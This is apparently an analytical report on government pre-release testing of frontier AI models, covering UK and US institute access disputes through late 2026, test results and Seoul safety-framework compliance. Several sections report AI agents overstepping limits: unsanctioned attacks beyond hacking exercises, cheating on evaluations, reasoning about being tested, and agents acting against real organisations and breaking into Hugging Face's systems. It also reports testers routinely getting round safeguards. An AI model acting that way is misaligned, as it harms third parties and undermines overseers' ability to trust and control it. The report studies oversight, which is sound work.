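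Governments remained interested outside the summits. The American institute went on evaluating models under its new name, and Britain kept its own institute. The governments with the closest ties to frontier developers evidently still wanted to know what the models could do, even when a summit no longer called for testing. By 2026 Japan was leading a G7 project on AI safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI was calling for an American-led forum to set standards, as CEPA reported.

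## Which models governments saw before release

UK AISI tested at least seven frontier models before release between early 2024 and November 2026. At least three others were released without UK AISI testing them first: Anthropic's Claude 3 in 2024, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in 2026. For many more models, there is no public evidence either way. The available evidence comes from company documents, the institute's own posts, journalists' unnamed sources and a letter to a parliamentary committee, and these sources sometimes conflict.

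### From one unnamed model to joint tests

The AI Security Institute first tested an unreleased model within months of Bletchley. The Chancellor mentioned the test in the Budget early in 2024, and in May the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) confirmed that it had tested a frontier model before deployment. The report named neither the model nor the developer, but it credited the "testing agreement at Bletchley" with producing "real engagement from the leading companies".

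Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models. Four people close to the matter said that neither company had let the British institute test them. Anthropic had launched Claude 3 in March, also without a test by the institute. Unnamed insiders disputed Politico's account, so the claims on both sides were anonymous.

The report relied partly on anonymous sources, but Jack Clark's on-the-record comments make its claim about Anthropic fairly secure. The claim about OpenAI is weaker. It also describes a particular moment, so OpenAI could still have handed over its model in the days before launch.

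Politico's account and the institute's can be reconciled. The institute claimed only one test of one model, and according to the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind had given access when the other companies had not. If that is right, the unnamed model was probably Google's, and "real engagement" could refer to talks with companies that had not yet given any access.

The five models in the institute's first published results, from May 2024, were already public, according to the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's press release *Government's trailblazing Institute for AI Safety to open doors in San Francisco*.

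Access improved that summer. UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June, and shared the results with the American institute. After the American institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They published their report on Claude about four weeks after its release, and their report on o1 about two weeks after its release.

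These joint tests most closely match what the Bletchley statement described. The government of the developer's country made sure an external evaluation took place and brought in another government with the skills to help. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* described a continuing collaboration with both institutes.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It published no details of its safety testing at the time. When a journalist asked whether it had shared the model with governments, it did not answer.

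On 29 August, PauseAI UK published an open letter from 60 members of the UK Parliament to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories came from several parties and included Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary. They accused the company of violating international pledges on AI safety, wrote that releasing the model without information about testing "sets a dangerous precedent", and asked Google to clarify its commitment.

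A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with UK AISI and with outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google also said that it had given UK AISI the model only after release. Without that detail, readers could easily have concluded that the government had tested the model before release. The timing was established only after five months, a campaign and a journalist's questions.

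Google seems to have given the institute earlier access to its next major model. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked which new models the institute had received, and treated it as known that it had received Gemini 3 before the model's release in November 2025. The minister did not confirm this, saying that the government gives no running commentary.

### Releases in stages

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners and decided against a public launch. UK AISI had access and published an evaluation of the model's hacking skills that month. Whether this was a test before release depends on whether giving a model to selected partners counts as releasing it. Neither summit text defines deployment.

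On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The evidence that UK AISI tested the model before its public release is unusually good, because both the Cabinet Office and the head of UK AISI stated that the institute had done so.

The AI Security Institute's later publications are less useful for establishing when it received each model. In December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported how those two models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol performed on a simulated company network. All three were already in use by then, and a report published after a model's launch does not by itself show when testers received it.

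The accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports that the institute tested all three with their cyber safeguards disabled. The public cannot use such versions, so testers need the developer's cooperation even after launch. Google may therefore have given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro that ordinary customers did not have, but it did so too late to affect the launch.

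### The dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the original Mythos model. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeated the claim but cautioned that it had not been independently verified.

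Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described a fear that only the US government would review frontier AI, and concern that the Trump administration had disclosed little about its own AI security framework. The two worries are connected because other countries can hardly rely on American tests without knowing what they involve.

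Anthropic had some reason to be careful about foreign access, because in June the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and its publicly available counterpart, Fable 5. Like UK AISI, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get Mythos 5.1. After months of talks, it began testing Mythos 5 the week after the newer model launched. This looks more like a general restriction on foreign access to the newest model than a quarrel with UK AISI, though nobody has confirmed such a restriction.

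The Next Web collected differing reactions from outsiders. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" because the British institute had more capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such decisions, and thought Britain could not seriously plan to rely on UK AISI for more than two years. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

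Google kept Gemini 2.5 Pro from the institute before launch, seventeen months before Anthropic did the same with Mythos 5.1. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times called Mythos 5.1 the first major model a company had withheld in this way, which cannot be right. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* made the narrower claim that this was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release.

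Even the narrower claim doesn't account for Claude 3, which Anthropic launched in March 2024, before it had any working arrangement with the institute. A safer claim is that Mythos 5.1 is the first Anthropic model known to have bypassed UK AISI since the company began giving the institute access in mid-2024. Others may have done so without anyone reporting it.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* added that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Neither company replied when ITPro asked for confirmation.

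The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* explains that Politico had two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official defended the request, saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Bloomberg, in a report that NDTV Profit carried, made the stronger claim that the administration told the companies to withhold their models until American authorities had judged them secure. Unlike a test, which ends on some date, that condition could delay a release indefinitely.

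The British could still test a model before release under a rule that the Americans test first. If the policy covered every frontier model, it covered GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI still tested before its release. The British would miss their chance only if the American tests lasted until the launch. The reports do not show whether that happened with Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna. The Indian Express, carrying a Reuters report, noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

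In September, Henry de Zoete, the head of UK AISI, wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He confirmed the test of GPT-6 Astra and wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when it came out. The letter is the best evidence in the dispute because it is an official, on-the-record statement from the body that would have done the testing. Until then, the claim that Britain had not seen the model before release rested on a newspaper's sources. De Zoete added that his staff were in daily contact with companies including Anthropic and had long-standing arrangements to test their models.

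On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech at Imperial College London that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had been working with the Americans and the companies "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks took place at the UN General Assembly and at Dumfries House in Scotland, where the King had gathered leading AI developers. "Retain" implies that Britain never lost access, but Bloomberg described the outcome as the reversal of an American policy.

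Argon was a weak example. Google had announced the model on 30 September and, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, was rolling it out first to vetted cybersecurity experts. Google was also taking part in a voluntary American process for access before release. By the time of Narayan's speech, some outside users could have had Argon for twelve days. Britain had access before the general public, but there is no evidence that it had access before those experts. The reported White House request was addressed to OpenAI and Anthropic, so access to a Google model could not show that the request had been dropped.

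When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models.

### The models of November 2026

The November launches were a better test of the reversal because they came from the two companies in the reported request. On 9 November Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model, the direct successor of the model UK AISI had missed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that UK AISI and two outside evaluators, METR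 and Frontier Design, tested the underlying model before release.

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's own account of a model's tests and safeguards. The blogger thezvi noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the card includes cyber evaluations by UK AISI and by Irregular, a private security company.

According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the institute ran cyber tests on a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. The tests ended four days before the launch. SecureBio, a private evaluator that tested for biological misuse, had much longer. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists access on 26 October, preliminary findings four days later, updated versions of the model on 6 November and a final report on 13 November.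 UK AISI may have had the model for other tests outside its four published days, but on the published dates SecureBio started fifteen days earlier, which left OpenAI time to respond and send back a new version before launch.

The Next Web wrote in September that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. By November, Mythos 5.1 did look like an exception, at least within Anthropic's Mythos line. But the American position had apparently changed by then, so we cannot tell from the November tests what Anthropic would have done otherwise.

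### The access record

The table covers models with public evidence about government access, or with a credible report that a government lacked it. If a company released a model in stages, the table gives the date of the first stage.

| Model | Developer | Release | Government body with access | Before or after release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed frontier model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | UK AISI | Before | AI Security Institute |
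| Claude 3 | Anthropic | March 2024 | Not UK AISI | No British access before release | Politico |
| Next models from OpenAI and Meta | OpenAI, Meta | Spring 2024 | Not UK AISI when Politico reported | Unclear | Politico |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | UK AISI, which shared its results with the US institute | Before | SC Media |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Anthropic | 22 October 2024 | UK AISI and the US institute | Before | The institutes' joint report |
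| o1 | OpenAI | 5 December 2024 | UK AISI and the US institute | Before | The institutes' joint report |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | UK AISI | After | TIME |
| Gemini 3 | Google | November 2025 | UK AISI | Before, on the word of a member of Parliament | Question to Narayan |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026, partners only | UK AISI | No public release; unclear whether before partners | The Next Web |
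| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | UK AISI; ENISA from September | UK AISI unclear; ENISA after | ITPro, The Next Web |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September 2026, partners only | American organisations comparable to UK AISI | Before; no British access | The Next Web, ITPro |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026, in stages | UK AISI | Before the public release | ITPro |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Anthropic, OpenAI | 22 September 2026 | US authorities first, on the White House's reported request | Unclear | ITPro |
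| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 30 September 2026, vetted users | UK AISI by 12 October; Google also in a US process | UK AISI before general release | The Indian Express, BOL News |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | UK AISI | Before | Help Net Security |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | UK AISI | Before | Constantin |

Nearly every row in the table concerns the British institute. It has published more about individual models than the American institute has, and British journalists and members of Parliament have asked more questions about it. The American institute may well have seen models that the table lists only under Britain.

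Every named model in the table that a government is known to have seen before release came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Meta appears only because it had not given access, and none of the other companies that signed the Seoul commitments appears.

### Whether Google and Anthropic broke a promise

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mythos 5.1 are the clearest cases of major models that UK AISI did not see before release. Whether a company broke its pledge depends on which text is used and how it is interpreted.

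| Text and reading | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley statement, read literally | Not broken by Google | Not broken by Anthropic |
| Bletchley, official British reading | Broken | Broken if the promise was to Britain; kept if any government's test counts |
| Bletchley, cooperation on the companies' terms | Not broken | Not broken |
| Bletchley, the critics' reading | Nothing binding to break | Nothing binding to break |
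| Seoul commitments, on any reading | No promise of government access to break | No promise of government access to break |

British officials have described the pledge in different ways, and whether Anthropic kept it with Mythos 5.1 depends on which description is used. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, wrote in 2024 that companies had agreed that "governments" should test their models. American bodies had Mythos 5.1 before launch, so if they tested it, Anthropic did what he described. But the British government had also welcomed commitments to work with its own institute to allow testing before deployment, and by that description Anthropic fell short.

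Google could offer a different defence, that it had already met its promise before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Britain's summary of Bletchley says that companies agreed to support testing of the "next iteration" of their models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out more than sixteen months later, after Google had released other new models. Anthropic could make the same argument more strongly about a model released almost three years after the summit. This reading is legalistic and would reduce a scheme for testing frontier models to a single round of tests, but nobody can rule it out without an agreed text.

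Both companies have a weaker case on their June 2023 promise of "early or priority access". Google gave access after launch, which is hard to call early, but it might count as priority access if the institute received a version that customers did not. Anthropic gave Britain no access to Mythos 5.1 at launch. If the June promise covered every major model, this is the clearest breach on record. If it meant only a general practice of cooperation, Anthropic can point to the British tests of its models before and after Mythos 5.1.

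Anthropic may not have had a free choice. The reported White House request concerned the later models of 22 September, but the unnamed official described it as standing policy. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because the US government wanted it to, it still did not give Britain what it had promised, but much of the responsibility lies with that government. No comparable explanation has emerged for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

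The governments also made commitments. With Mythos 5.1, the United States appears to have played the role that the Bletchley statement gives to the country where a model is developed. The statement's loose clause on sharing results allowed the United States not to share its own.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is more awkward for Britain because Google DeepMind, which the statement lists separately from Google, has its headquarters in London, while Google's are in California. If that makes Gemini partly a British model, Britain had the same role as the United States in ensuring that someone outside the company tested it before release. A test by one of the private firms Google named would have been enough if it took place before 25 March.

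Under the Seoul commitments, Google and Anthropic could leave the British institute out of testing without breaking any clause. Testing by private firms or American bodies would count as the external red-teaming mentioned in the preamble. The lawmakers' complaint that Google published too little about its safety tests has a firmer basis in that text, because the companies promised transparency there.

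### Why there is no compliance rate

The share of models in the table that UK AISI had access to before release depends on how the unclear cases are counted. Eight rows show that it had access before release, and three show that it had access only afterwards, if at all. The share is 73 percent if the unclear cases are left out, but 57 percent if the institute also missed Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna.

Neither figure measures how often companies give access. No government keeps a public register of the models it has tested, so the table includes only models for which a company or the institute publicised a test, or a journalist learned of a refusal. It omits any model that the institute tested quietly, and any that a company launched without offering anyone access if no reporter asked about it. There is no way to tell which of these omitted groups is larger, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

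The total number of models is just as uncertain, because the summits set no threshold for which models count as frontier. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are two products with the same underlying model, and a single test covered both. If that counts as two successes, then Fable 5.1, which came out on the same day as Mythos 5.1, might have to count as another failure.

Companies also build models that they never release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. That model's existence became public, but a company that cancels a model before announcing it need not tell anyone, and outsiders then cannot know whether a government had tested it. Leaving out unreleased models would exclude the cases in which testing might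 have mattered most.

Calculating a reliable rate would require knowing which models governments received, in which versions, when they received them, and when developers released them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders can piece together part of this from the institute's four days of cyber testing and SecureBio's timetable. For most of the other models in the table, they know only that a test took place before launch, so the rate would count a few hours of access the same as several weeks.

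## What the tests changed

The British institute set out the limits of its tests before it had run any. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government warned that evaluations might not reveal everything a model can do or prove that its safeguards work. The institute would therefore not certify models as safe or take responsibility for their release. It hoped instead to help companies and governments make better-informed decisions. According to techUK, the institute described itself as a "supplementary layer of oversight".

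By that standard, a test is useful if it leads someone to make a better decision, such as fixing a fault or delaying a launch. Evidence of such decisions is harder to find than evidence that the tests took place.

### The first joint tests

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, was the first model for which the British and American institutes shared the results of parallel tests before release, as MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes ran separate tests and gave Anthropic their findings before the launch.

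The testers compared Claude with three models already on the market, because a new model adds less risk if people can already get the same help from an existing product.

In many of the tests the model worked as an agent. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes the procedure:

1. The testers' software sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far.
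2. The model proposes an action.
3. The software carries out the action in an isolated computer environment and adds the result to the record.
4. The cycle repeats until the model finishes or runs out of time.

In December 2024 the institutes published a similar report on OpenAI's o1. The table gives some of the main results for both models.

| Model | Test | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
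| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| o1 | US: 40 public hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | UK: hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |
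| o1 | UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 46% | 46% |

Small differences in these scores mean little. On the American hacking challenges, Claude solved 13 of 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. The o1 model led by ten percentage points, but with so few challenges, its score has a standard error of about eight points by the institutes' own formula. In the British tests, o1 showed no improvement at the apprentice level and scored lower on the easier tasks. Together, these results suggest that neither model was much better at hacking than what people could already use.

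In biology, Claude scored well below human experts on most of US AISI's questions about practical research when it had no extra tools, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it was given tools. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

Both institutes could routinely get round the version of Claude's safeguards they tested. Earlier research had found the same weakness in other systems, and the institutes pointed out that developers have other ways to prevent misuse. Anthropic had the findings before it released the model, but the institutes do not mention any resulting change in their summary.

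US AISI and UK AISI (2024) received an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools and lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version. They adapted their software to compensate, and warned that a better-optimised version might score higher. The test did not cover safeguards, perhaps because they were incomplete.

Experts from the US National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read records of o1's attempts. They judged how realistic the challenges were and what the model's strengths might mean for real attacks. A company would find it hard to get that kind of advice elsewhere.

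### Flaws that OpenAI fixed

The clearest evidence that government testing led to fixes comes from OpenAI's September 2025 account of its work with the two institutes. The account covers GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for its user. OpenAI launched both that summer.

The American institute had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later tested the released version. It found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Early access helped the testers understand the product, but OpenAI fixed the flaws after launch, so this is only partly a success for testing before release.

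UK AISI examined the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. It began in May 2025, before either launch, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, which OpenAI used to strengthen the safeguards. That September, UK AISI published a post on improving model security through "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI has an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. But it also had to admit flaws in its products, which makes the account more believable.

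The longer collaboration probably mattered as much as the testers' skill. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the institutes had a limited time to test the model before launch and then reported their findings. When testers work with a developer for months, the developer can change a safeguard and ask them to try again.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

By 2026 the British tests had become much harder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a set of 95 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4.

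UK AISI also uses simulated networks to test whether a model can combine many steps into a complete attack. One, modeled on a company's network, requires 32 steps. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete that attack, succeeding in two of ten attempts.

In 2024 the institutes reported scores below 50% on apprentice-level tasks, and less than two years later the best models passed most of the expert tasks. The 2024 and 2026 tasks were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Without its own tests, the British government would have had to rely on companies' claims for much of this information.

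UK AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, without being told to, would attack targets outside its hacking exercises, such as software that other people depend on. The exercises were difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, so the model could not harm anyone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes the results.

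Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Writing clearer instructions is therefore a practical step for companies and users, although it did not remove the problem entirely.

The results are hard to interpret because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes they are, the test is weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But UK AISI noted that, in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. UK AISI was running further experiments on this. In a separate simulation of work at an AI company, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research.

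OpenAI's own tests were more reassuring. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks and flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket, a software security company, cautioned in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that better behaviour in these tests did not show that Astra would stay within its limits everywhere. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in its simulations Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models.

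The two sets of results can both be right, since ordinary coding and frustrating hacking exercises are different situations. This is a good argument for outside testing, because a government team found a weakness in a situation that OpenAI's own coding simulation did not cover. OpenAI then published the weakness, but still launched the model.

### Repairs, restrictions and policy

The best-documented fixes are for the two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's own account. There may be many more. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with finding "dozens of vulnerabilities" through evaluations before release. It cites the annual report of the department that runs the institute, so this is largely the government's assessment of its own work. The count also includes all flaws found, whether or not they were fixed.

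OpenAI's account is again the main evidence that testing strengthened safeguards, this time those against biological misuse. Stronger safeguards can still fail. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced a new automated attack that worked against the best-defended systems. Testing is useful here because it makes misuse harder and finds the next weakness early, but a single round of repairs is unlikely to be enough.

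**Releases delayed or restricted.** No public record shows that a government test stopped or delayed a release. The well-known restrictions of 2026 have other explanations. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced hacking features for a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company judged the model to have reached the "Critical" level in its own safety framework, based partly on internal tests and work by Irregular.

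Anthropic likewise decided on its own not to release Mythos Preview to the public. A link to government testing seems more plausible for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. UK AISI had just found a similar weakness in GPT-6 Astra, which may have made OpenAI more cautious, but OpenAI has not said so, and its own tests had raised the same concern.

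Governments could also have influenced releases privately. UK AISI says in its careers material that close collaboration lets it "support" companies' safety-related decisions. A company that postponed a launch by a week after a worrying result would have no duty to announce it. Nobody has shown that the tests affected a release, but I would not conclude that they never did.

In May 2024 Ian Hogarth, the chair of the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called assessing risks to inform policymakers the institute's "core work". Some of that information clearly reached other parts of government. American security agencies reviewed the o1 results, and UK AISI has worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI. In its review of 2025, UK AISI listed preparing the government for "plausible futures" among its achievements.

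Policies that changed because of a particular test are much harder to find. Ministers may have received useful private briefings, but Britain still hasn't passed the kind of law on frontier models that Labour promised in 2024.

### Too little time

A short test is more likely to miss a dangerous capability than to falsely indicate one. In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI expected users to find more ways to improve the model's performance and get around its safeguards. They thought longer tests with more resources would support firmer conclusions, and planned more extensive tests after release.

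Private evaluators have the same difficulty. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for three days, according to OpenAI's system card. Apollo saw few cases of deception but often found the model reasoning that it was being tested. With so little time, Apollo did not consider the low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. UK AISI's published cyber tests of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days.

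Giving testers more time would not alone solve every problem. In 2026 UK AISI found that letting models use more computing power changed which tasks they could solve, so test results depend partly on the testers' budget. It also found that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, so testers have to read what a model did as well as check its final answer, which takes time.

Sayash Kapoor, who researches AI evaluations, told the Associated Press that an agent might book a flight correctly but make a serious mistake along the way. He said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

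Realistic tests can also be dangerous. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute gives models open internet access and turns off some safety filters to find out what they can do. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine hacking test. AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, UK AISI described security changes it had made since and published an investigation into the behaviour of the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

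The Astra test avoided this danger by simulating everything, but that made the result harder to interpret. Testers therefore have to choose between safe conditions and conditions that resemble real use.

### Results the public cannot see

Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed report on how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone trying to make one, and publishing a flaw before the company fixes it would help attackers.

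When test results are not published, outsiders cannot tell whether a test found nothing or something alarming. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the public has the American biology scores but not the British ones. If the British tests found a serious problem, we do not know whether Anthropic fixed it before release.

Even when institutes withhold the details of a test, they could publish how many serious problems they reported, how many the company fixed before launch, and whether they tested the fixes. This information would give attackers little help and would show whether the tests were making a difference.

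### Models in use before release

A developer's staff may use a model long before customers do. During that time, the model can write code and operate tools inside the company, so some risks begin well before launch.

During an internal evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then introduced stricter controls on training and testing, and paused work that did not meet them. It required its Astra model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, restricted its use at first, and monitored it for behaviour that might require someone to stop it.

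These were OpenAI's own controls. A government test in the last few days before launch could not have prevented an incident that happened months earlier. To catch such risks, outside testers would need access before employees start using a model widely, or even during training, as some participants at Bletchley had suggested.

In July 2026 UK AISI described early lessons from testing the internal monitoring systems of frontier AI companies. Testing these systems may be more useful than another round of questions just before launch, because a company can use the same monitor on many models.

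### The American institute falls silent

The American institute has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has had trouble keeping a leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

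The institute stopped publishing reports fairly suddenly. In July it published a joint assessment with UK AISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and in August Congress began asking about the halt. The institute may still be testing models privately, which could benefit companies and officials, but outsiders can't judge the work.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money. OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, had asked policymakers to give the institute more funding and support.

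## Whether companies did what they signed at Seoul

The only promise with a deadline in the Seoul commitments was that each company would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a framework, though one of them had only a draft at the deadline and another was apparently late.

### Who published a framework

In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies that had published a safety framework and another thirteen that had promised one at Seoul. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced one, more than half of them in 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

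The watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported on the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker checked every component of the promise, so companies could not pass just by publishing a document. Ten companies missed at least one component. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, divides them into four that had partly complied and six that had not complied.

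METR, one of the private evaluators that test models before release, keeps a simpler list of companies that have published a framework for severe risks. An early copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven companies, including xAI with a draft, and names Nvidia among those that had not yet published one. Nvidia had signed the commitments only three days before the deadline. A later copy lists twelve companies.

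| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published by about the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Draft in February 2025, final version in August | xAI |
| Published later | Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| No framework at the latest count | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

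The first row is partly an inference. The Midas Project gave six companies an F, and six of the original signatories are missing from METR's list of published frameworks. If these are the same six, the other ten had published something by mid-February 2025.

Counts of the defaulting companies differ because sources treat IBM and Samsung differently. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR puts neither company in its list of published frameworks nor among the six companies with nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight defaulters, which must include both. The eight also include all three Chinese signatories.

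*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found no framework from the same six companies. If one of them argued that its models are not advanced enough to count as frontier AI, it would be hard to see why it signed. Mistral AI has defended its general approach to safety by saying that its models are open, so businesses can add the controls they need, an argument it could have made in a framework.

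### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a document that contained very little. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the contents of the twelve frameworks, and several of its elements correspond to promises the companies made at Seoul.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
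| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| When and how often to evaluate | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 | None |

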